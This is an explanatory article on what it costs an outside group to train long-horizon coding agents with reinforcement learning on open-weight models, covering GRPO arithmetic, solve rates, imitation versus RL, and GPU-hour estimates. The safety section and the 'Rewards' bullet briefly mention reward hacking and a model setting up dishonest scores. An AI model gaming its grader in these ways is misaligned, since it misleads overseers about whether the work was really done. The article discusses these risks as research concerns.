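# What it costs an outside group to train long-horizon agents by reinforcement learning on open-weight models

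## How an agent is trained by trial and error, and who pays for what

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a language model to carry out tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The model attempts the task in a software environment, a grader scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so an outside group, meaning any team that did not develop the model, can download it and train it further in this way. The group pays for that training itself, and its costs include more than graphics processors (GPUs).

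Outside groups of quite different sizes have done this. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the cloud company Nebius trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public code repositories, rose from 11% to 39%. Small commercial models have since passed 70%, but the team's detailed recipe is still useful. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much bigger project. Cursor, which makes a code editor, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, and raised the score on its own benchmark from 36.0 to 61.3. Reinforcement learning accounts for only some of that gain, because Cursor first gave the model further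 pretraining on code.

### One training step

One of the Nebius team's example tasks comes from DeepChem, an open-source Python library for chemistry. A user noticed that the library still gave a stored dataset's old size after a program replaced part of the dataset with a shorter version. The user guessed that the fix was "probably a simple one", and the maintainers fixed the bug by adding one line to a file of more than two thousand lines.

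The environment for this task is a copy of the repository from before the repair and the software it needs. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that the model can damage without harming anything else. The task is the bug report and a grader. The grader here is a test that fails on the old code. It builds a dataset of ten rows, removes one, and checks that the library gives nine.

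The model starts from the bug report and a description of its tools. In each turn it writes some reasoning and one command. A program called the harness runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the text the model reads before its next turn. For example, the model might list the files, write a short script that reproduces the wrong size, search for the function that replaces the data, edit a few lines and run the script again. The attempt ends when the model issues a "submit" command or runs out of turns. The limit was 40 turns in the first stage of training and 80 in the second. The grader then runs the test. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, less a penalty for taking many turns.

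A complete attempt of this kind is called a rollout, and its horizon is its length, measured in turns or in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). This method compares rollouts of the same task, so the Nebius team ran ten for every task, each from a fresh copy of the repository. The ten differ because the model picks its words partly at random. In the first stage, the team took 300 tasks at a time, which makes 3,000 rollouts, used the informative ones to update the weights a few times, and then repeated the process with the updated model. The whole run took more than a hundred iterations.

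Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, divide a system like this into three parts. The generator runs the model on GPUs and produces the rollouts. The environment executes the commands and returns the reward. The trainer, also on GPUs, updates the weights and sends the new version to the generator. The parts need different hardware, so GPU prices alone are not enough to work out the cost. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) lists three resources needed for the rollouts alone: GPUs for the model, capacity on the host machine for running sandboxes, and processors and memory for compiling code. Generating rollouts can also take more GPU time than training. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the generator had 192 GPUs and the trainer 64, and the generator was still the slower of the two. The Nebius team used the same 128 GPUs for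 both jobs in turn, while many newer systems do both at once.

### How scores become a weight update

The usual rule for turning scores into weight changes is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems, and *FC-SWE* (2026), on software agents, still takes it as the baseline to beat. GRPO judges each rollout against the others in its group, meaning the rollouts of the same task in the same training step. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

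$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose eight rollouts attempt the DeepChem bug and two pass, with no length penalty. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The trainer applies a rollout's number to every token the model wrote in it, making those tokens more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

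| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows, all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula actually gives zero divided by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The update then has no difference between success and failure to learn from. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove more generally that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the update points from the average failing rollout towards the average passing one, and the standard deviation of the rewards sets its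 strength. The update is therefore strongest when half the rollouts pass.

A group of eight rollouts that all pass or all fail teaches the model nothing, but the trainer still pays for all eight. If each rollout passes independently with probability *p* (the task's solve rate), the probability that a group of *G* is unanimous in this way is *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. In the second case, the trainer has to pay for about 24 rollouts, on average, to get one group of eight with mixed results. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 215,000 mathematics problems with known solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The same problem occurs in agent training. When Chen and colleagues trained the open-weight model GLM-5 on coding tasks, all sixteen rollouts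 passed on 55% of the problems, on average, and the model's reward stayed flat. *DAPO* (2025), the variant of GRPO that the Nebius team adapted, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones. This makes each update more useful, but the trainer still pays for the discarded rollouts. Picking tasks of suitable difficulty beforehand is cheaper.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from a reference copy, which can move the weights even when every advantage is zero. A more important qualification in practice is that rewards are often not purely pass or fail. If eight rollouts all pass but one loses 0.02 for being slightly long, dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only failure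 in the group. Cursor leaves out the division for this reason.

### What long horizons add

Long rollouts use more tokens. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, each at most 1,024 tokens long, so all 64 together come to at most about 65,000 tokens. That was the limit for a single rollout in the first stage of the Nebius run, and the limit rose to 131,000 in the second stage. The mathematics training in *DAPO* had a limit of 20,480. The average rollout is shorter than these limits, but the average can change during training. In the GLM-5 experiment, the number of tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51 and the responses within each turn also grew longer, so an estimate based on the first day's rollouts would have been far too low.

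Each rollout also needs a live environment. A coding agent needs its own working copy of a repository from the first command to the last, whereas a mathematics grader only has to compare an answer with a stored one. According to *CodeGrep* (2026), each standard SWE-bench image (the packaged repository with its software) is 1 to 3 gigabytes and takes minutes to download, and thousands of them need terabytes of disk. *CodeGrep* cut the set-up time to milliseconds by keeping the files and dropping the installed software. It could do this because its agent only searches and reads code, but an agent that has to run tests needs that software. Live environments also break, so *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* discards rollouts in which the sandbox failed to start or the compiler ran out of memory, even though they have already used GPU time.

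Another difficulty is that the agent gets only one score, at the end of each attempt. A failed attempt at the DeepChem bug might contain twenty sensible turns and one bad edit, and GRPO penalizes all of them equally. Golubev and colleagues call this a fundamental challenge, because spreading one number over thousands of tokens makes updates noisy and inefficient. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the noise but takes more compute. The alternative is to score intermediate steps, for instance by giving credit for passing some of the tests, but somebody has to design those scores.

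### Why the cost matters for safety

Some safety researchers propose that developers restrict this sort of training or do without it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue for a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, with a training objective independent of interaction with the real world. For systems that do act, they name a short planning horizon as one way to reduce the danger. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, would reward each step by an overseer's judgement of how useful it looks, and never by its outcome, so that training gives the model no incentive to set up a dishonest score several steps ahead. Short-sighted training is an older idea, discussed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), and the worry about lost performance is also older. *An Approach to Technical AGI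 Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a naive version could produce agents incapable of long-term planning, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend their method for today's systems. If a developer accepts that loss and publishes the weights, other people have a reason to train the missing skill back in, and the limit holds only to the extent that this is expensive. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers, and they do not think technical measures alone can deal with such risks. The Nebius and Cursor projects show that outside groups can add a good deal of long-horizon skill, but neither team started from a model whose developer had deliberately left that training out, and adding the skill to such a model could well cost more.

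### What the outside group pays for

The developer has already paid for pretraining. The outside group's own costs fall under six headings.

- The starting model. The download costs nothing, but the choice affects every later cost, and some models need preparation. Qwen2.5-72B often failed because it wrote commands that the harness could not read. The Nebius team first trained it to imitate 6,548 of its own successful rollouts, a step known as supervised fine-tuning, and this alone took it from 11% to 20%.
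- GPU time, for the generator as well as the trainer. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one GPU for one hour.
- Sandboxes. Each Nebius agent asked for only half a processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory, but 3,000 of them running at once would need 1,500 cores.
- Environments and their tasks. The Nebius team drew on a public collection of 21,336 tasks and kept 7,249. Where no such collection exists, a group has to build environments or buy them from the start-ups that Barber and Denain describe in a study for the research institute Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people in the field.
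- Rewards. Running a test costs little. Making sure that a pass means a solved problem costs more, and the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed put reward hacking, a high score without the intended work, among their main concerns.
- Skilled work. Midway through the Nebius run, the team upgraded its inference software, and the new version quietly changed how the model sampled its words. Scores improved at first, then got worse after five to ten iterations. They recovered only once the team had restored the old sampling.

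## Choosing the starting model and deciding whether reinforcement learning is needed

An outside group first has to choose which open-weight model to train. This choice determines the price of each rollout and how many rollouts succeed, and a low success rate can multiply the total cost many times. The group also has to decide whether it needs reinforcement learning (RL), because training a model to imitate successful rollouts sometimes produces a better agent for less money.

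### What separates one starting model from another

Larger models usually do better but cost more to run. *Klear-AgentForge* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, used imitation alone to train two sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight model family. The 8-billion-parameter version solved 38.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and the 32-billion-parameter version solved 55.2%. Larger models also need more hardware. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran RL on 8 GPUs for models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and on up to 32 GPUs for 14 billion.

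Parameter counts mean different things for dense and mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it has a total size and a smaller active size. Qwen3-Coder-480A35B, for example, has 480 billion parameters in total and 35 billion active ones. Computation per token depends mainly on the active parameters, but the GPUs have to hold every parameter. At two bytes each, 480 billion parameters take up 960 gigabytes, or twelve 80-gigabyte GPUs, and training needs several times more memory. A model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters takes up 60 gigabytes and needs much less computation per token than a dense model of the same total size.

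Context length, the number of tokens a model can take in at once, limits an agent's whole rollout and affects scores considerably. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, list Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight coding model with 24 billion parameters, at 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token context, 59.1% with 64,000 and 68.0% with 256,000. They also warn that doubling the context often nearly doubles the memory required. Anyone comparing two published scores should therefore check that the contexts match.

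The starting model's licence determines what the group may do with the trained model. Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and publication of the trained model. The custom licence of Qwen2.5-72B, the model used in the Nebius run, requires very large companies to ask for permission. A group that wants to imitate a proprietary model also has to read that model's terms of service, since several developers forbid using outputs to train competing models.

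The developer's prior agent training can matter more than any of this. *Klear-AgentForge* compares two Qwen3 models, each with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. The general-purpose model scored 17.6% on SWE-bench Verified and the coding model scored 51.6%. The 51.6% comes from a different test set-up, but Shen and colleagues still list the coding model at 45.0% with a 32,000-token context. A group can get that difference just by downloading the coding model, and may then find that it doesn't need to train anything.

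### The starting solve rate

RL can only reinforce successes that the model already produces now and then. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* and its rollouts are independent. All *n* rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Solve rate *p* | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 64 | Average rollouts per success |
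|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 14.9% | 72.6% | 50 |
| 20% | 83.2% | over 99.9% | 5 |

Larger groups do not reduce the cost of a low solve rate. At a solve rate of 0.1%, a group of 64 is nearly eight times as likely to contain a success as a group of 8, but it also costs eight times as much. With either size, the developer pays for about 1,000 rollouts to get one group the model can learn from.

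With the 300 groups of ten rollouts in the first stage of the Nebius run, a model that solved each task 20% of the time would have at least one success in about 268 groups. A model with a 2% solve rate would have one in about 55, and a model with a 0.1% solve rate in about three. The weakest model would need roughly 90 times as many rollouts as the strongest to make the same first update. That ratio shrinks as the weakest model improves, so it applies to the start of training, not to the total cost.

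Real tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes an average solve rate misleading. Qwen2.5-72B solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on a single attempt. If every task had that solve rate, the model would solve about 70% of them at least once in ten attempts, but Golubev and colleagues measured 31.0%. The model solved some tasks often and most not once in ten attempts, so a team has to measure the solve rate of each task to know how many groups of attempts will be useful for training.

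### Starting without agent training

Most published costs are for training models that could already use tools, at least clumsily, so they may underestimate the cost for a model whose developer deliberately left out tool-use training. Two experiments give conflicting evidence on this.

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), from OpenThoughts-Agent, a large academic project to publish training data for agents, applied RL directly to Qwen3-8B. Alibaba had already trained this model for chat, but it performed poorly in the project's harness. After RL, its score on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified fell from 5.3% to 1.0%. Its score on 100 terminal tasks rose from 1.3% to 7.8%, so the model did learn something. When the team first trained the same model to imitate another model's rollouts, its score on the SWE-bench tasks was 23.7% before RL and 35.7% after.

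He and colleagues had more success from an even earlier starting point, Qwen3's base checkpoints, which are pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. After RL, their software agents solved 18.0% to 26.1% of SWE-bench Verified, depending on whether the training tasks came from one code repository or eight. So imitation is not strictly necessary, but the base model could already solve some tasks before RL. It solved about 19% of the mathematics and coding tasks at least once in eight attempts, which implies an average solve rate of at least 2.6%. In preliminary tests, versions trained to follow instructions reached higher scores.

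The training was also very long, with 1,000 updates of 2,048 rollouts each. That is about two million rollouts, compared with roughly 25,000 in the main OpenThoughts-Agent run. The difference in length may explain the different outcomes, but nobody has tested this. For their main experiments, He and colleagues report 0.5 to 20 GPU-hours per run, but this figure is not safe to reuse. A typical run processed about 5.2 billion tokens, so finishing in 20 GPU-hours would require 72,000 tokens per second on each GPU, including the time for weight updates. That is implausibly fast for an 8-billion-parameter model.

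Neither experiment used a model whose developer had deliberately removed agent-like material from pretraining. Qwen3's base checkpoints were trained on a great deal of code and probably some records of tool use. The extra cost for a model trained on neither is unknown. If its solve rate were near 0.1%, the table suggests direct RL would be very expensive at first, and a sensible group would get successful attempts from another source.

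### Imitating the model's own successes

The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on successful rollouts. The simplest version, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model on its own rollouts after discarding the failures.

The Nebius run of August 2025 is a well-documented early example. Golubev and colleagues had the original model attempt every training task ten times, with a worked example in the prompt. About 9% of the 72,490 attempts passed, which gave them 6,548 successful rollouts. They excluded any turn with a badly formed command from the training signal. The table shows the scores on SWE-bench Verified after this training step and after each stage of RL.

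| Stage | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-72B | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After rejection fine-tuning | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After RL with a 65,000-token context | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After RL with a 131,000-token context | 39.0% | 58.4% |

Imitation fixed much of the formatting trouble in a single pass over the data, but RL produced two thirds of the total improvement. The second RL stage is harder to justify. It added 3.3 points here, some of which probably came from testing the final model with a longer context than its predecessor. On two sets of newer tasks, the score went from 36.5% to 35.0% and from 31.2% to 31.7%, both within measurement error.

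This method needs no stronger model, but like RL, it yields little to train on when the starting model rarely succeeds. At a solve rate of 0.1%, those 72,490 attempts would have produced about 70 successes instead of 6,548.

### Imitating a stronger model

A group can avoid that problem by taking the rollouts from a model that already succeeds, called the teacher. Shen and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, built their method for a team of one researcher, two engineers and two advisers with 32 GPUs. They pick a random function in a code repository and tell the teacher only vaguely that something is wrong with it. The teacher makes a change and describes it, then starts afresh and tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. The line-by-line overlap between the two changes serves as a rough check, so no one has to write or run tests.

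They trained Qwen3-32B on such rollouts, with the open-weight model GLM-4.6 as the teacher. The trained model reached 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token context and 54.2% with 64,000. They estimate that generating enough data and training on it to beat earlier fully open agents costs $2,000, or 40 GPU-days, which is about $2.08 per GPU-hour. They estimate that matching Devstral-Small-2 would cost $9,000. Their best model roughly matches Devstral-Small-2 at the shorter context, so $9,000 may be the better estimate of its cost.

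Shen and colleagues also say their approach is 26 times cheaper than RL, based on a curve fitted to their own results. They compare it with SkyRL-Agent, an RL-trained agent of the same size that scores 39.4%. The comparison is fair for a group that has access to a good teacher model, but it leaves out what the developer spent on making the teacher good, including on RL.

Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 rollouts from GLM-4.7 that covered a broad range of tasks. The trained model scored 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified and averaged 44.8% over seven agent benchmarks, where the original model averaged 22.8%. In the same comparison, the SERA model averaged 28.1%, and two agents trained with RL on software tasks averaged about 27%. Training a model to fix Python repositories evidently helps little with finance or medical-records tasks, whichever method the group uses.

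The appendix lists 480 GPU-hours for training the 32-billion-parameter model (5 hours on 96 GPUs) and 2,880 for the 8-billion-parameter one (30 hours on 96 GPUs). The 480 figure is probably too low, because training a model four times larger on the same data should not take a sixth of the time, even with five passes instead of seven. Neither figure includes the compute used to run the teacher.

*Klear-AgentForge* shows how much a base checkpoint can learn by imitation. Its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model started with no instruction training and learned from about 2.4 billion tokens of tool-use and coding data, much of it from stronger models. A low starting solve rate need not be expensive to overcome if another open-weight agent can act as teacher, so withholding agent training may not make a published model expensive to convert. The experiment does not settle this, because Qwen3's developer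 had not tried to make conversion difficult.

### When RL is worth adding

| | Imitation (SFT) | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Source of successes | A stronger teacher, or the model's own past successes | The model's own attempts during training |
| Grader | Helpful but sometimes unnecessary | Essential |
| Sandboxes | Only while collecting rollouts | Throughout training |
| Main limit | The teacher's ability | A solve rate near zero, or a faulty grader |

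Supervised fine-tuning depends much less on accurate grading than RL does. Shen and colleagues found that training on rollouts whose final change had nothing in common with the intended one worked as well as training on fully matching ones, in tests with up to 7,400 examples. *Klear-AgentForge* likewise reports a negligible effect from removing rollouts that failed their tests. A flawed rollout can still show a model how to search a repository and edit a file. In RL, the model learns only from the grader's scores, so a test that passes wrong answers will train the model to give them.

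Imitation can also fail. When the Kuaishou team applied its recipe to a model that had been trained for long reasoning, nearly all scores fell to zero because the model used up its token limit thinking before it acted. In a comparison of five candidate teachers, Raoof and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest on their benchmarks but produced the weakest student, which averaged 11.9% against 18.2% for GLM-4.7's student. A student also rarely becomes much better than its teacher. After 8,000 rollouts on the web framework Django, at a cost of $1,300, a SERA model solved 52.2% of the Django tasks and its teacher solved 51.2%, a difference within the uncertainty. Shen and colleagues accept that RL may be the only way to improve a model that has no stronger teacher.

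How much RL adds after imitation varies a lot. RL raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 18.5 points from 20.5% in the Nebius run, by 12 points from 23.7% in the OpenThoughts-Agent run (on its 100-task sample), and by 2.2 points from 38.2% in *Klear-AgentForge*, where validation scores began to fall after about 40 steps. These results fit the idea that RL adds less after thorough imitation, but the three projects differed in too many other ways to prove it.

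RL does not always take more GPU time than imitation. The OpenThoughts-Agent RL run, which started from a model already trained by imitation on a small dataset, took 46 hours on 24 A100 GPUs, or about 1,100 GPU-hours. The RL model averaged 27.9% over the seven benchmarks. The same 8-billion-parameter model trained by imitation alone on 100,000 rollouts averaged 27.4%, and that training took about 2,900 GPU-hours on newer chips, going by the appendix's figures. The imitation-only model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified (38.9% against 31.9%) but lower on terminal tasks. Much of what a group saves with imitation is engineering work, since it does not have to keep thousands of sandboxes running in step with a trainer.

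A pilot can settle most of this before the group spends much money. The group could run the candidate model once on each of 1,500 representative tasks, in the harness it plans to use. If every attempt fails, the average solve rate is very likely below 0.2% (the 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts), and direct RL is unlikely to work. The failed rollouts are still worth reading, because some failures may come from badly formed commands, which are much easier to fix than a lack of ability. If a fair number of attempts succeed, the group can rerun the promising tasks to find those of medium difficulty. For its coding-contest training, the Kuaishou team sampled eight answers to each problem and kept only the problems the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

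## Estimating the GPU-hours of a training run

A pilot like the one just described also gives a group most of what it needs to estimate the cost of a full run. The estimate is a single fraction:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{steps} \times \text{tasks per step} \times \text{group size} \times \text{tokens per rollout}}{\text{tokens processed per GPU-hour}}$$

The estimate of GPU-hours is the total number of tokens in all the rollouts divided by the whole system's average speed in tokens per GPU-hour. That average counts every GPU the group rents, including any that sit idle.

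### What sets each term

A step is one round of rollouts and the weight update that follows. Nobody knows in advance how many steps a run will need, so teams usually train until a validation score stops rising. Step counts from different projects also can't be compared directly, because the GPU-hours per step vary. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent for 4,000 steps in about 16 hours on 256 GPUs, which is roughly one GPU-hour per step. In the AppWorld run worked through below, each step took 30 GPU-hours.

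The number of tasks per step and the group size multiply the cost directly. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, suggest setting the group size from a pilot. If the hardest tasks have a solve rate of *p*, and the team wants a proportion τ of their groups to contain at least one success, the group size should be about

$$G \approx \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a solve rate of 5% and a target of 80%, this gives 31 rollouts. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes independent rollouts and uses a solve rate from a small pilot. The number of tasks per step should include tasks whose groups the trainer discards.

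Tokens per rollout means the average, not the limit, and includes the prompt and tool output as well as the text the model writes. This average can rise or fall during training. Rollouts grew from 18 turns to 25 in the software-agent run described in *SKYRL-AGENT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), but got shorter in the AppWorld run.

The speed is the hardest term to guess. It depends on the model, the GPUs, the length of the rollouts and the time the GPUs spend waiting. Running a few complete training steps with the intended settings is the safest way to measure it, because a test of generation alone leaves out the weight updates and the slowest sandboxes.

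### A worked example: the AppWorld run

AppWorld is a simulated set of nine everyday applications, and an agent completes tasks in it by writing Python code that calls them. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on its 90 training tasks, using all 90 in every step. The share of test tasks that the model solved rose from 22.8% to 79.5%, with a limit of 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens. The run had 90 steps and a group size of 32:

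$$90 \times 90 \times 32 = 259{,}200 \text{ rollouts}$$

It processed about 3.47 billion tokens and took 42 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 2,690 GPU-hours. The remaining quantities follow by division:

$$\frac{3.47 \times 10^9 \text{ tokens}}{2{,}690 \text{ GPU-hours}} \approx 1.29 \text{ million tokens per GPU-hour}$$

$$\frac{2{,}690 \text{ GPU-hours}}{259{,}200 \text{ rollouts}} \approx 0.0104 \text{ GPU-hours, or 37 GPU-seconds, per rollout}$$

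The token count is about 13,400 per rollout, which matches the logged averages of 2,417 tokens for the prompt and 10,979 for the rest. The total therefore counts each token once, even though the system both generates it and trains on it. Estimates that use the figure of 1.29 million need to count tokens the same way. Using the token limits instead of the averages would have given 7,400 GPU-hours, nearly three times the actual number.

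Calculating the GPU-hours from the chip's specifications instead gives far too low a figure. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six more. For a model with 14.8 billion parameters and 3.47 billion tokens, that is about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100, Nvidia's standard data-centre GPU of recent years, can do about 10¹⁵ per second at its peak, and at that speed the whole run would take 115 GPU-hours. Pu and colleagues do not name their GPUs, but on H100s the real run would have used about 4% of the peak. Most of the gap arises during text generation, because the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new token and spends more time reading than calculating. Some of it comes from GPUs that sit idle until slow rollouts finish.

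Pu and colleagues also repeated the run with 8 rollouts per task instead of 32, and the score fell from 79.5% to 63.1%. They warn that this comparison overstates the benefit of more rollouts per task, because the 8-rollout run had the same number of steps and therefore a quarter as many rollouts in total. They did not try 8 rollouts per task with four times as many steps, a test they call the most important open check on their central claim.

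The smaller run would have taken about 670 GPU-hours at the same speed, and it achieved 40 of the 57 points that the full run gained. A team short of money might reasonably accept the smaller gain, although each score comes from a single training run.

The formula can also give a rough range for runs whose GPU-hours are unpublished, such as Pu and colleagues' second experiment. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on software repair for 260 steps, with 64 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task, or about 266,000 rollouts. At the AppWorld speed, the run would have taken about 2,800 GPU-hours if its rollouts were as short as AppWorld's and 8,400 if every one had reached its limit. The smaller model should make the run faster, but software sandboxes are slower to start and test, so the true figure could lie somewhat outside that range.

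### Published runs and what they would cost to rent

*Athanor* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that carry out training research, prices its GPU time at $3.49 per hour, based on the rates of 41 cloud providers. At that price, the AppWorld run would cost about $9,400, or 3.6 cents per rollout. The SERA budget in the previous section works out to $2.08 per GPU-hour, so a careful choice of provider and chip could save 40%.

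The table applies that price to runs on different GPUs, so it shows roughly what each would cost to repeat, not what the team paid. The oldest run is *DeepSWE* (2025), by Together AI and the research group Agentica. It raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42% and produced one of the best open-weight coding agents of its time. A year later, the software-repair run by Pu and colleagues reached 47.9% with a model less than a third of the size. At the cheap end, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, trained 8-billion-parameter coding agents on four GPUs. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *More Methods, Better Agents?*, compared GRPO with ten variants that use self-distillation, in which the model receives extra hints during training and acts as its own teacher.

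| Run | Model size | Hardware | GPU-hours | Rollout limit | Result | Cost at $3.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, GRPO on household tasks | 9B | 8 H800s, 22 hours | 177 | 50 turns | 34.6% → 62.7% | $620 |
| Xu and colleagues | 8B | 4 H200s, 72 hours | 288 | 35 turns, 28,672 tokens | SWE-bench Verified 26.6% → 30.2% | $1,000 |
| Pu and colleagues, AppWorld | 14B | 64 GPUs, 42 hours | 2,690 | 50 turns, 32,768 tokens | 22.8% → 79.5% | $9,400 |
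| Zheng and colleagues, agentic coding | 32B | 256 H100s, 16 hours | 4,096 | 72 turns, 61,440 tokens | Six versions of the reward, nearly equal solve rates | $14,300 |
| Cao and colleagues | 32B | H100s | 4,601 | 50 turns, 32,000 tokens | SWE-bench Verified 24.4% → 39.4% | $16,100 |
| Together AI, DeepSWE | 32B | 64 H100s, 6 days | 9,216 | 100 turns, 64,000 tokens in evaluation | SWE-bench Verified 23% → 42% | $32,200 |
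| Zhong and colleagues, whole study | 2B, 4B and 9B | 8 H800s per run | 12,124 for 132 runs | 4 to 50 turns | Two of ten variants beat GRPO on average | $42,300 |

Cao and colleagues say that they cut the training cost by more than half compared with earlier models of similar performance, but their table lists 4,601 H100-hours for their model and 9,180 for DeepSWE, a saving of 49.9%. In their shared test set-up, their model scored 39.4% and DeepSWE 36.4%, though DeepSWE scored 42.2% in its own harness with a longer context.

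Most of that saving came from needing fewer rollouts. Cao and colleagues trained for 125 steps and DeepSWE for 200, both with 512 rollouts per step. If the two GPU-hour totals cover exactly those steps, each rollout took 259 GPU-seconds in Cao and colleagues' run, only 20% less than the 323 in DeepSWE's. Cao and colleagues needed fewer steps because they gave their agent a better code-search tool, which gave it more successes to learn from. With only a command line, the agent could leave 50 of the 64 tasks in a step unsolved. Their scheduling software also made generation 1.55 times faster, but that figure is relative to a simpler scheduler in their own system, not to DeepSWE's. An outside group may therefore save more by improving its agent's harness than by using its GPUs more efficiently.

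GPU time per rollout can also reveal doubtful figures. Xu and colleagues trained their GRPO baseline on 8,000 tasks for three passes with groups of 8. That makes 192,000 rollouts in 288 GPU-hours, or 5.4 GPU-seconds each, a seventh of the AppWorld figure. The smaller model and newer GPUs explain some of this difference. The rollouts may also have been very short, or training may have stopped before the third pass. A group planning a similar run should not count on 288 GPU-hours until its own pilot confirms the figure. The gains were also modest, with plain GRPO adding 1.4 points and the extra training objective that Xu and colleagues propose adding another 2.2.

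He and colleagues give a figure of 0.5 to 20 GPU-hours per run, which looked too low in the previous section. Their main set of experiments took about 32,000 H100-hours for 324 runs, an average of 99 per run. Even that average may be low, because for a typical run of 5.2 billion tokens it implies 53 million tokens per GPU-hour, about forty times the AppWorld speed.

### Longer rollouts and larger models

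Zhong and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on the same hardware for four benchmarks with very different turn limits. Their GRPO runs show how GPU-hours grow with the horizon.

| Benchmark | Turn limit | Rollouts | GPU-hours | GPU-seconds per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-QA (answering questions by searching) | 4 | 51,200 | 47 | 3.3 |
| WebShop (finding products) | 15 | 12,800 | 65 | 18 |
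| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 20 | 12,800 | 89 | 25 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 50 | 12,800 | 177 | 50 |

Training takes close to one GPU-second for each permitted turn. GPU time grows steadily with the number of turns partly because the agents see only their last two to four turns, so a late turn takes about as long as an early one. Other choices also affect the total. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports about 180 GPU-hours for an ALFWorld run on four A800s, while runs in *How Much, Then Where* (2026), on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, average 40 to 48 GPU-hours on A100s.

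Most coding agents keep the whole rollout in context, so the arithmetic grows faster than the rollout's length. The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, an operation called attention. For Qwen3-8B, attention adds about 18% to the arithmetic of a 10,000-token rollout and about 180% to that of a 100,000-token one. The longer rollout has ten times as many tokens but needs about 24 times as much arithmetic.

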